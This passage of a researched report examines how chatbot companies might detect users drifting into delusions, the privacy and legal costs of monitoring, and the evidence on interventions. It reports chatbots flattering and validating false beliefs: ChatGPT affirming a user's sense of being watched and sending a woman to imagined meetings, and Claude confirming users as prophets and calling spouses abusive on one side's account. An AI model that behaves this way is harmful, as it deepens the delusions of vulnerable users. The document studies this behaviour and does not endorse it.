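Moore and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Their labelling model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of 560 messages. Chance agreement would have been about 49%, given the share of messages that the model and the humans each labelled yes. The model's agreement was therefore 29 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 51, which gives a kappa of 0.566. The humans' kappa with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.613.

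Three people rated each message. They were unanimous about 88% of the random messages but only 60% of those the model had flagged. So people mostly agree that an ordinary message is ordinary, but a company would be asking its reviewers about flagged messages.

When the researchers checked the model's flags by hand, they confirmed 85% of those for suicidal thoughts but only 62% of those for violent ones. For delusions, Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's messages were easier to label than the user's, which is another reason to check the chatbot first. Their classifier was wrong about a quarter of the chatbot messages it flagged and a third of the user messages, and human raters also agreed more often about the chatbot's messages.

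Raters with clinical training still disagree. The clinicians in OpenAI's review agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the chatbot's reply was desirable, not whether the user was deluded. Raters with clinical experience agreed about as well when they judged whether reports to the Human Line Project described delusions.

In a test on 50 conversations rated by one human labeller, the Anthropic classifier matched the labeller's exact rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level can change the base rate a lot, because conversations with moderate or severe potential were about six times as common as those with severe potential alone. The researchers had even less evidence for checking the 0.048% figure, because they had only a handful of clear examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have turned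 up many spurious cases while they searched for those examples. That is a reasonable argument, but it is not a measurement of the false-alarm rate.

Better labelling would not completely solve the problem, because the text often doesn't show whether a user is expressing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues defined endorsing a delusion as apparently believing something impossible or highly implausible, and excluded stories, jokes, figures of speech and hypotheticals. A labeller therefore has to decide whether the user means a statement before deciding whether it is delusional. Nora's belief is difficult to label even if she means it, because people do arrange stones on purpose, and the only implausible part is that they did it for her.

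Doctors physically examined Østergaard's patient with the plan to beat the tariffs and admitted him to a ward. If they had seen only his chats, they would mainly have seen a student with a trading method and strong opinions about trade policy, and many students have both.

### Harmless users who resemble real cases

Most of the harmless users a detector flagged would write the same kinds of things as deluded users, but for other reasons.

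**People who write fiction or role-play may trigger false alarms.** Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to check Replika's messages for claims to have a body, and it flagged 26.7% of them. Of the flagged messages, 77% contained actions set between asterisks, compared with 25% of unflagged messages. The model may have taken stage directions such as "sits down beside you" literally. Sharma and colleagues' classifier for users who treated Claude as a master wrongly flagged people who wanted Claude to call *them* master, and some whose code contained the comment "Problem solved, my master".

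Exempting anything that looks like fiction would be simple but unsafe. One person whose logs Moore and colleagues studied began by writing stories with a chatbot and ended up believing it was a conscious version of one of the characters.

**People with religious or spiritual beliefs.** In one group of severe conversations in the Anthropic study, users said they were prophets, shamans or chosen ones, and Claude confirmed it in capital letters. Some of those users may have been ill, while others may belong to communities where such a calling is unusual but respectable, and where a minister or an elder would know how to respond. A rule based on what is "highly implausible" depends on who decides what is plausible. It would flag beliefs from a new or minority religion more often than those from a large one, because a classifier was trained on far more texts that treat the large one as normal.

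**Amateur theorists.** The study also describes users who claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis, explained dark matter or derived the constants of nature. Most such claims are wrong, but holding a wrong theory is not a mental illness, and many retired engineers enjoy working on one for years. These users are also getting harder to judge, because AI now does help people solve famous problems. Brooks's case was worrying less because of his theory than because he missed meals, slept too little and called security agencies.

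**People with real grievances.** Some people who say that somebody is following them are right. If Jane Doe's complaint is accurate, her former boyfriend was sending reports to people she knew. Had she told a chatbot this, it would have sounded very much like a persecutory delusion. Sharma and colleagues also describe conversations in which Claude declared a user's husband or wife abusive after hearing only one side. Claude had no grounds for its certainty, but some of those spouses presumably were abusive, so a classifier that correctly flagged Claude's overconfidence could still wrongly treat the user's belief as false. A false alarm that led the chatbot to doubt an abused person's account could do more harm than the original flattery.

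A company can't easily measure its false alarms by counting complaints, because a deluded user would call the flag a mistake, just as the novelist would. In the Anthropic study, most users who had adopted a distorted belief kept believing it, and users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

### How precise a flag must be for each action

A precision of 6% is hopeless for some purposes and perfectly good for others. Let *B* be the benefit of an action to a real case, *C* its cost to a harmless user, and *p* the precision of the flag. On average the action does more good than harm if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that

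*p* must be greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The flag needs a precision of only 9% if the action harms a wrongly flagged user a tenth as much as it helps a real case, but 67% if it harms them twice as much. The ratios in this table are rough guesses, but the order of the actions is harder to dispute.

| Action | Assumed cost of a mistake, as a multiple of the benefit | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
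| Gentler, less flattering reply | 0.01 | 1% |
| Break reminder | 0.02 | 2% |
| Switch to another model | 0.1 | 9% |
| An employee reads the chats | 0.5 | 33% |
| Notice to a chosen contact | 2 | 67% |
| Account suspension | 4 | 80% |
| Police visit | 99 | 99% |

A detector with 99% specificity could justify the first two actions. At 99.9%, it could also justify switching models and, barely, having an employee read the chats.

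Changing the chatbot for everyone is equivalent to flagging every user, so the precision equals the base rate. At a base rate of 0.07%, there are about 1,400 users who are not in trouble for each one who is, so the change is worthwhile if it harms each of the 1,400 less than about 1/1,400 as much as it helps the person in trouble. This standard is hard to meet when the change is an interruption, but reducing flattery meets it easily because many of the other users would benefit too.

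Even mild actions can upset users. Users objected strongly when OpenAI moved sensitive GPT-4o conversations to another model. In 2025 Anthropic's software began adding hidden reminders to long Claude conversations, telling Claude to look out for signs of mania, psychosis or lost contact with reality. Many users complained that Claude had started to question their mental health in the middle of ordinary work. How a company carries out an action therefore affects where that action belongs in the table. The chatbot could ask Nora what else might explain the stones, and a novelist asked the same question by mistake would hardly notice. If the chatbot instead suggests that the user may be unwell, a mistake does much more harm, and a precision of 6% is no longer good enough.

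Human review can raise precision before a company does anything more serious. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the real cases they read and wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless ones. At a detector specificity of 99%, they would confirm 504 real cases and 999 harmless users, a precision of 34%. At 99.9%, they would confirm 504 real cases and 100 harmless users, a precision of about 83%. On these assumptions, that is enough to notify a chosen contact and just enough to suspend an account.

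But the reviewers would be reading the same words that the software got wrong, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes. Trained raters often disagree about flagged messages, so a 10% error rate may be too optimistic. The first detector would also send them the chats of about 10,000 harmless people for every million users. According to the Pulitzer Center, one former member of OpenAI's overstretched review team felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

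The formula also assumes that the action helps the real cases. If a suspension or a clumsy warning makes a deluded person worse, *B* is negative and no level of precision justifies acting.

A police visit needs by far the most certainty because it can end in a death, even when the person really is ill, as Alex Taylor was when his father called for help. None of the combinations above comes close to 99% certainty. A credible threat to someone's life might still justify the call, but the company would then be acting on the threat, not the user's beliefs, and threats have their own base rate and false alarms.

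## Privacy, and the case for leaving adults' beliefs alone

A false alarm intrudes on the user even if the company never acts on it. Software or an employee has to read a novelist's drafts and consider whether the author is ill before concluding that the drafts are only fiction. Most people would mind that, and being cleared afterward wouldn't help much.

### What each candidate reads, infers, keeps and passes on

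The table describes what each of the four candidates would have to do to catch a growing false belief. For the safety record and the company, catching one would require more than any company has announced.

| Candidate | Reads | Infers | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, within the conversation | The current chat, which it must process anyway to reply | Whether its next reply would feed a false belief | Nothing beyond the chat itself | Nothing |
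| A safety record kept across conversations | Several weeks of chats, or notes on them | How the user's certainty and doubts have changed | A dated note about the user's state of mind | The note, to later chats |
| The company | Potentially every chat, plus hours of use | Whether the user is in trouble | Scores, flags and reviewers' decisions | Chats to reviewers; in rare cases, information to a contact or the police |
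| Clinicians, families and chosen contacts | Usually none of the chat | Whether the person is ill, from sleep, mood and history | Medical notes and memories | Clinicians share little without consent; relatives may tell anyone |

Intruding more on a user's privacy doesn't reliably help them more. The model adds almost no intrusion, and only the model can decline to name the Lattice on Nora's second evening. An employee who reads a month of her chats intrudes far more and still can't tell whether she is sleeping. Her sister didn't have to intrude to learn about the stones, because Nora told her.

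The safety record comes closest to a real trade-off between detection and privacy. It is the best way to notice that Nora has stopped mentioning chance, but it keeps a running account of what an apparently healthy adult believes. The company's most useful step is to make the chatbot less flattering for everyone, which doesn't require keeping a record of anyone's beliefs.

Relying on the people around a user to notice a problem keeps the chats private, but it can expose the user in other ways. No confidentiality rule binds a sister, and Nora might mind the whole family discussing her much more than she would mind a stranger reading her messages.

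### The case that nobody should watch

International human rights law protects freedom of thought more strongly than almost any other right. In *Freedom of thought*, a report to the United Nations, Shaheed (2021) proposes that the right has four parts: people need not disclose their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means, and states should create conditions in which people can think freely. A government may restrict what people say to protect public safety or health, but it may never restrict what they think, even if their beliefs are false or there is a national emergency.

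It is less clear whether typing to a chatbot counts as thinking or speaking. Shaheed describes a theory that diaries, notebooks and search histories can be part of a person's thinking, and cites the Canadian Supreme Court's remark that many thoughts take shape only when people express them. Many people use chatbots this way, to try out an idea before deciding whether they believe it. But Shaheed also warns that protecting such records absolutely would cause complications, for instance in the justice system, and notes that the right to privacy already protects them, though less strongly.

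ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lists factors that scholars would use to decide when the absolute protection should apply. They include how severe the intrusion is, whether it exposes something like a religious belief, how vulnerable the person is and how much power the other side has. Most of these factors count against a delusion detector, which would look for beliefs, often religious ones, in people who may be ill, on behalf of a company they can't easily question.

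Soviet psychiatry shows how judging people's beliefs can be abused. The authorities put at least 20,000 dissenters in psychiatric hospitals, which avoided embarrassing political trials and made the dissenters' ideas look like symptoms. Psychiatrists could diagnose "sluggish schizophrenia" even in people with no symptoms of psychosis, on the assumption that symptoms would appear later. They could count "reformist delusions", in effect a conviction that society needed to change, as evidence for the diagnosis.

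An early-warning system for false beliefs would uncomfortably resemble this, because it too would treat an ordinary remark as the first sign of something worse. Without intending any abuse, the company could decide which beliefs are implausible and keep a list of the people who hold them, and a government could ask for the list later. ODIHR gives measures against extremism as a more recent example of states interfering with thought. It cites an Amnesty International report on the chilling effect of Britain's Prevent duty, which requires schools, hospitals and other bodies to look out for people who might be drawn into terrorism.

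Many users also confide in a chatbot because no person is listening. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) cites an analysis of reviews of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, in which users described their relief at disclosing feelings without human scrutiny. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) reports a survey of people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. They tended to prefer AI to human sources of help at that moment, and 32% had no professional or peer available.

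If people who confide only in a chatbot learned that an employee might read their chats, some would say less. They would lose their only confidant, and the detector would have less evidence to work with. Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether his discoveries were real, but someone who expected the company to open a file on them for asking might never ask.

Monitoring would also make a common delusion, that of being watched, partly true. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, believed that people were watching him. A chatbot on a monitored service couldn't honestly tell such a user that nobody was reading the conversation. It could say only that somebody might be, though not for the reason the user believed.

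### Why the argument does not rule out every safeguard

The diary comparison fails because a chatbot replies to what the user writes. ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was right to feel watched. If freedom of thought includes protection from having one's thoughts improperly altered, a chatbot trained to please its users may threaten that freedom at least as much as a program that monitors the chatbot. This is a good reason to monitor the chatbot's messages, but a weaker reason to monitor the user's. The chatbot's messages can also reveal what the user believes, as when a reply praises "your proof that the stones are a message."

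Another difference is that a chatbot company lacks the state's power to detain people. The treaty on freedom of thought binds states, and Soviet psychiatry was dangerous because the state could lock people up. A company can't detain Nora, and if its model asks her what else might explain the stones, she can ignore the question. But a company's record can reach someone who does have the power to detain her, and it would be just as useful to a government as a record the government had compiled itself.

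Respect for people's autonomy can also be too literal. Shah and Morrin's patient at first refused treatment, yet he voluntarily kept to the "no ChatGPT" rule after he left hospital, and he seems to have come to accept at least part of what his doctors did. His case supports intervening when someone has plainly lost the ability to decide. It shouldn't be extended to Nora, who still has that ability. Later gratitude is a risky test of whether an intervention was right in any case, because people pressured into a new belief are often grateful too.

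So the argument from autonomy is strong against keeping lasting records and reporting to third parties, but weak against making chatbots flatter people less.

### OpenAI's disclosure about the police

OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that when users were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who might refer an imminent threat to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". The post also discussed a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and falsely believes they can drive around the clock. For that user, OpenAI planned only to improve ChatGPT's reply, so that it would explain the danger and recommend rest.

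Al-Sibai describes the hostile reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Critics objected that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse, and that surveillance introduced to address violence would be extended to other things. Al-Sibai also asked what would stop someone from typing threats while posing as an enemy to get the police to raid that person's home. Sam Altman had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy that people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, thought the critics had got what they asked for, since people had been blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did.

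heise's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* pointed out that the statement about self-harm suggests OpenAI at least knows about such conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its monitoring in more detail. Automated systems analyse users' content and behaviour at scale, and trained staff assess flagged chats together with patterns over time. Users can appeal against a ban, but they can hardly contest a flag they don't know about.

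After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, critics instead attacked OpenAI for telling the police too little. In a letter reproduced by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said it tries to identify signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority of its users. Global News reports that the company had already loosened its criteria so that a user need not spell out the target, method and timing of an attack. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, experts urged caution about privacy as the Canadian government threatened a new law. Four Canadian privacy regulators also jointly investigated whether OpenAI had complied with privacy law, according to paNOW.

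Cases from 2026 show the benefits and risks of referring users to law enforcement. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) (roughly, "The first person arrested because an AI called the police") concerns a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who typed detailed plans to kill an ex-girlfriend and confirmed in the chats that she did not know about the threats. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. It is hard to argue that privacy should have protected those messages.

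In another, less clear Florida case, a woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) attributes the account to an arrest report alleging threats against a sheriff's office, and notes that Anthropic has not confirmed it.

A farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son, after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He denies guilt. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports his lawyer's complaint that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators couldn't tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him, which is a key question in a delusional spiral.

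Rijo also notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with the 200 referrals and did not say how many led to charges. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, adds that the company's first regular safety report is due in early 2027.

All these referrals concerned violence. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about one for every four million weekly users, based on ChatGPT's size in October 2025. Telling outsiders about even 1% of the users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania would mean about 5,600 reports a week, so referrals would become routine if they were extended to false beliefs.

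### What the law protects

European law is the strictest about what a detector would infer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data about a person's physical or mental health unless an exception applies. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that the ban on processing sensitive data covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only by inference. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct. A label such as "possible delusion" would therefore very probably count as health data, even if it were attached to the novelist's account.

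A detector can create sensitive data where there was none. For example, Nora's questions about ratios reveal nothing about her health until a program labels them.

The exceptions don't fit Nora's case well. One covers emergencies in which a person's life is at stake and they can't consent, but Nora can. Another covers important public interests, but it requires a specific law. Without such a law, a company would probably need her explicit consent, which she would have to be able to withdraw as easily as she gave it. She could also ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. That would be useful to the novelist, but Nora might learn from her file that a program had classified her as deluded.

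American privacy law depends more on who holds the data than on what it reveals. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that handle data for them. If Nora describes her sleepless nights to a psychiatrist, HIPAA covers the notes, but it doesn't cover the same description typed into an ordinary ChatGPT account. Some states go further. Washington State's consumer health data law, for example, explicitly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data.

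HIPAA is less of an obstacle for families than people often assume. It limits what a psychiatrist may tell Nora's sister, but the psychiatrist can still listen to her.

Chatbot conversations also lack legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain confidential conversations out of court (TechSpot, *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*). The US Supreme Court recognised one for licensed psychotherapists in 1996, largely because patients won't speak frankly if they fear disclosure. The same reasoning seems to apply to people who confide in a chatbot.

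Governments are asking for chats more often. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of accounts in the second half of 2025 and says the company disclosed data in response to 62. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of users, but people in a custody dispute or a fight over a will would have a strong reason to seek a dated note about someone's grip on reality.

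Huxiu points out that the US Stored Communications Act also lets a company hand over data without a request in an emergency, but sets no detailed standards for doing so. The emergency must involve a danger of death or serious injury, so a false belief alone wouldn't qualify.

### Designs that intrude less

**Detection that leaves no record** is the least intrusive kind of monitoring. A program checks the chat, adjusts the reply and keeps nothing, but it can't detect a belief that grows over several chats, and nobody can audit its mistakes afterwards. As a compromise, a company could keep only the simple account score described earlier. The only past data the score needs is the previous day's figure, so the company could discard everything else, and a month of ordinary chats would shrink the score to about 4% of its original size. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the score whether the user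 believed in the Lattice or was writing a novel about it, and in Europe it would probably still be health data.

Keeping safety notes for only a short time limits how much a company can leak or hand over. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries, which do not cover false beliefs, for a limited time. The drawback is that a belief that escalates slowly can keep developing after the notes about it are deleted. A company also can't guarantee deletion, because a court can order it to preserve data. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a lawsuit. Litigants could similarly demand any safety notes that a company stores.

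**Opting in** addresses most of the autonomy argument, because users who ask for a safeguard are exercising their autonomy. It also suits the GDPR's requirement of consent. But it mainly reaches people who already know they are at risk. Nora had no reason to sign up before the first evening and would have seen even less reason in the second week. Users who did sign up could withdraw when they most needed the safeguard. Delaying withdrawal by a few days might help, but European rules on withdrawing consent could make that difficult.

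**Notices without transcripts** alert a contact that something is wrong without showing what the user wrote. Trusted Contact works like this for self-harm, and so do OpenAI's alerts to parents. The contact can't tell a real crisis from a misread joke, which is one reason OpenAI has a person review every alert first. This keeps the chat private from the contact but exposes it to a stranger. For a false belief, it might be better to help the user share an excerpt, including the chatbot's replies, with somebody they choose.

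**Aggregate analysis** lets a company learn from conversations that no employee reads. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio for their study of Claude. Language models described the conversations, then the software grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group without quoting anyone at length. The summaries showed that Claude distorted users' view of reality more often by agreeing with them than by making things up, so Anthropic knows what to fix. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't follow a belief from one week to the next, and no one could find Nora from a group summary. Software also still processes every chat, which won't satisfy people who object to any analysis.

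**Processing on the user's own device** could track changes over time without the company keeping a file on the user. A small program on Nora's phone could compare her chats from several weeks and show the result only to her. No chatbot company appears to offer this for false beliefs. The company would not see the program's conclusions, but it would still receive the chats themselves unless the chatbot also ran on the phone. Nora would decide whether to act on a warning, and the company would never find out how often the program was wrong.

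Critics might distrust even a detector that runs on the user's own device. In 2021, Apple proposed checking photos on iPhones for known images of child abuse before they reached its servers. Privacy experts objected that governments could make the software look for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A detector of implausible beliefs would be even easier to repurpose, because there is no agreed list of what it should find.

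### What users accept

No published survey appears to have asked chatbot users whether they would accept monitoring for false beliefs. The nearest evidence concerns mental health more broadly. That literature describes users' relief at escaping human scrutiny, but according to *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, it also finds that they want a human in the loop as a safeguard. Many people probably want privacy ordinarily and a person who steps in during an emergency.

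*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) draws on interviews with 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. They saw a chatbot as a cheaper, lower-stakes alternative to therapy and were somewhat aware that they were sharing personal data outside a regulated clinic. Their decision to use chatbots anyway doesn't show that they would accept an employee reading the chats, or that they held nothing back.

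*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) reports people's views on a chatbot that screens for depression. Participants mentioned its potential for early detection 56 times and risks to data privacy only 11 times. But they knew they were being screened, so their views are weak evidence about people who think their chats are private. Participants who had used mental health services were also much less willing to recommend the chatbot.

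A better survey would ask separately about a program adjusting a reply, a company keeping a note for a month, an employee reading the chat, and a relative receiving a message. It should include people who have come out of a delusional spiral and ask them what they would want now and what they would have agreed to at the time.

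## Whether intervening helps the person

Users' consent to monitoring would matter little if the responses that follow did not help them. The earlier calculation of how precise a flag must be also depends on the assumption that each response helps the people who need it, and there is very little evidence for that. Researchers have scored thousands of chatbot replies to real and simulated deluded users, but have rarely recorded what happened to the person afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing responses in people with delusions.

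| Response | Best evidence about people, as opposed to the model's words | Did those people have delusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the belief | Randomised experiments that measured belief | No, they believed conspiracy theories |
| Expressing doubt gently | None | – |
| Changing the subject | None | – |
| Suggesting a break | None on reminders; a few hospital patients who stopped using chatbots | Yes, but they also had other treatment |
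| Ending the conversation | Indirect, from psychotherapy and crisis lines | Mostly not |
| Switching models | Individual accounts, such as Brooks's | Disputed in his case |
| Handing over to a person | Case reports, and a survey of people in crisis | Some did |

### Contradicting the belief

The best evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of false beliefs comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,193 US adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed their answer into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory, and the participant rated the statement again.

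In the second experiment, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of only 1.4 points among people who had chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the unrelated-chat group. The effect was large, but most people still leaned towards the theory afterwards.

The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

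| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Chatbot told to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so the small gaps in the table mean little. Without facts, the chatbot told stories and appealed to people's feelings, which was much less effective. When told to inform, it did far less to build rapport but worked about as well as the standard version. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots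 reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

A chatbot could give Nora facts of this kind, such as that eleven stones form 165 groups of three, so a few will roughly line up by chance. On the first evening, when she was only asking whether the line was odd, she was probably easier to persuade than the people in these experiments.

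By the fourth week, the experiments are a much weaker guide to what would help Nora. Delusions by definition resist contrary evidence, and nobody assessed the participants for them. The participants also named theories about public events, such as the moon landings, on which there is plenty of published evidence, but no archive can show that the stones carry no message for her.

The chatbot in the experiments had never agreed with the participant, whereas Nora's had named the Lattice and drafted her first chapter. Across three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, so Nora's trust in her chatbot might make a correction more persuasive, unless she suspected the company of tampering with it.

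The study also measured a narrow outcome, how confident people were in their beliefs. An earlier study of the same method found that the effect lasted two months, which is encouraging, but a confidence rating doesn't measure whether someone is sleeping, staying in touch with family or keeping their savings safe.

### Gentle doubt and a change of subject

OpenAI's example reply to a user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts combines contradiction with reassurance. The chatbot denies the claim, attributes the feeling to stress, suggests talking to a doctor or someone the user trusts, and asks which part is most frightening. Clinicians preferred the updated model's replies to GPT-4o's, but they were judging the wording. OpenAI has not reported whether users who received such replies felt calmer or believed their false claims less.

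Gentleness may still matter, even though rapport made so little difference in the conspiracy experiments. Those participants had signed up for a study, and only 5% of the people assigned to the full debunking conversation in the second experiment dropped out. A frightened user can simply close the chat. Warmth may keep that person reading even if it doesn't change their mind, but nobody has tested this.

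A model that tries to raise doubt gently can also reinforce the delusion. A rater for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noted that GPT-5 had done this while redirecting a user, because it borrowed the user's vocabulary in the same sentence. Telling Nora that the Lattice will still be there after a good night's sleep would likewise encourage her to rest while implying that the Lattice is real.

The case for changing the subject is mostly theoretical. At the rate Mehta and colleagues measured, a chatbot's delusional message would keep about 6% of its original influence on the chatbot's later messages after ten turns about something else. But they did not test deliberate changes of subject, and the figure describes the chatbot's messages, not the user's conviction, so Nora might enjoy ten messages about gardening and then go back to her book.

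### Suggesting a break

Break reminders could plausibly help, because lost sleep is both a warning sign and a possible cause of mania. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project. Of these, 42 described intensive use, meaning most waking hours or repeated sessions of at least eight hours, and 29 described lost sleep. The true numbers may be higher, because people wrote their accounts without a checklist of symptoms.

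Some patients have recovered after they stopped using chatbots completely, including the man whose care plan included "no ChatGPT". But he also received medication, and the drugs he had taken beforehand wore off, so it's unclear how much the break contributed. A reminder he could dismiss would also have been a much weaker measure than a complete break.

In the *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* survey, 16% of the people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis said they simply went to sleep afterwards. The researchers consider this less desirable than taking a positive step such as seeking support, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. This finding does describe what happened to the person, but it is self-reported and the survey had no comparison group.

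### Whether a chatbot should end the conversation

Morrin argues that abruptly ending a difficult conversation could harm the user, citing research on psychotherapy and crisis lines. Psychotherapy patients often leave early or have the ending imposed on them, and such endings are associated with poorer outcomes. Patients tend to do better when they and their therapist repair a strained relationship. Studies of crisis lines find that callers often improve during supported contact, and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt de-escalation and follow-up care.

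Morrin acknowledges that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful. The therapy evidence is especially hard to apply to chatbots, since patients who are already getting worse may be more likely to drop out. It also concerns losing something meant to help, whereas a user in a delusional spiral may be losing the main source of encouragement for a false belief.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the possible harm from a chatbot's sudden refusal "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". One of their examples is a social media user who felt that a chatbot offered unconditional empathy until a safety warning interrupted, leaving the user distressed and isolated. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating chatbot conversations, also lists "premature wrap-up" among the things that distress users. These are good reasons to study how chatbots end conversations, but neither paper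 measures how often an ending harms someone, or whether continuing would have been worse.

The opposing case starts from evidence that long conversations themselves do harm. In 2023, after its Bing chatbot had an unsettling exchange with the journalist Kevin Roose, Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone and temporarily capped their length. DelusionEval later found that a model's replies to deluded users got worse as the chat history grew. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), which introduces the New York Times story on Brooks, quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell as saying that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory. If a model can't correct itself, the obvious fallback is to end the conversation.

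A fresh chat also removes the earlier replies the model would otherwise build on, unless memory brings them back. But the user may react badly to losing the old chat or continue with another company's chatbot, and nobody has measured how often either happens.

The two sides disagree less if the limit is predictable. A limit that applies to every chat and that users know about from the start doesn't single anyone out as ill. A sudden refusal just after someone has confided a fear is much more like the therapist who walks out. Even a general limit would need an exception for someone in immediate danger, because the crisis-line evidence applies most directly to them. The chatbot could also stop helping with the belief but continue the conversation. For example, it could decline to write Nora's second chapter but still talk with her about how she is sleeping.

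Ni and Yang propose ending the conversation gradually. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis, acknowledges the user's feelings, says plainly which rule applies, offers two to four options and helps plan the next step. They have not tested this approach, and parts of their script would suit a delusional user badly. In the closing message, the chatbot promises that when the user returns, "we can keep building on what's working for you". Someone who believes the chatbot is a conscious partner could easily take that as confirmation.

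### Switching models and handing over to a person

Judging by tests of the models, switching from GPT-4o to a recent model looks like one of the most effective steps a company could take, but the effect on users is unknown. Moore and colleagues could identify the model for some of the messages in the 19 users' logs, and 11.8% of those messages came from chats with GPT-5. Sycophancy and delusional content continued in those chats, so the newer model clearly did not end every spiral, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models properly.

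The evidence on handing users over to a person is mixed. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* never called the helpline and was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call it. Respondents were generally open to help but wary of the human services available. Many of the 19 users also had repeated crises while chatting, which Moore and colleagues take as a sign that phone numbers may not work for everyone. They suggest that crisis responders could join the chat itself so that users wouldn't have to call, but nobody appears to have tried this with delusional users.

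How long a chatbot should keep recommending human help is a separate problem. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts refuses such help up to ten times. Depending on the judge, only 3% to 12% of replies mentioned the chatbot's limitations as a reason to seek a person's help, while 53% to 61% offered to continue the conversation. These figures cover only what the chatbots said, and they concern suicide rather than delusions. Still, they suggest that chatbots could easily improve by giving the user a reason to seek help instead of repeating a phone number.

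### How people came out of their spirals

There are no trials, so the closest evidence on what happens to people comes from accounts of how spirals ended. In the best-known example, Brooks checked his claims with Gemini, but he had already begun to doubt them when none of the people he had contacted responded (Michigan Public, 2026). He consulted Gemini himself and gave it a summary of his claims without the long chat behind them. None of these conditions would hold if a company switched Nora to another model without telling her. She has no doubts, hasn't asked for a second opinion, and would bring the whole conversation with her.

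OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that when Micky Small's soulmate failed to appear at the beach, ChatGPT named another time and place. Small went there too, and again nobody came. When she confronted the chatbot, it admitted having led her to a meeting twice but stayed in character, telling her, "Maybe I'm just the voice that betrayed you." The first failed meeting had not ended Small's belief, probably because ChatGPT was still there to explain it away.

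Other people came out of their delusions in different ways. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a 42-year-old New York accountant who became convinced that he was living in a simulation. His delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto with a similar belief, spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. A man called James was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across Brooks's story in the New York Times. A stranger's story may be easier to accept than a relative's objection because the reader doesn't have to concede anything.

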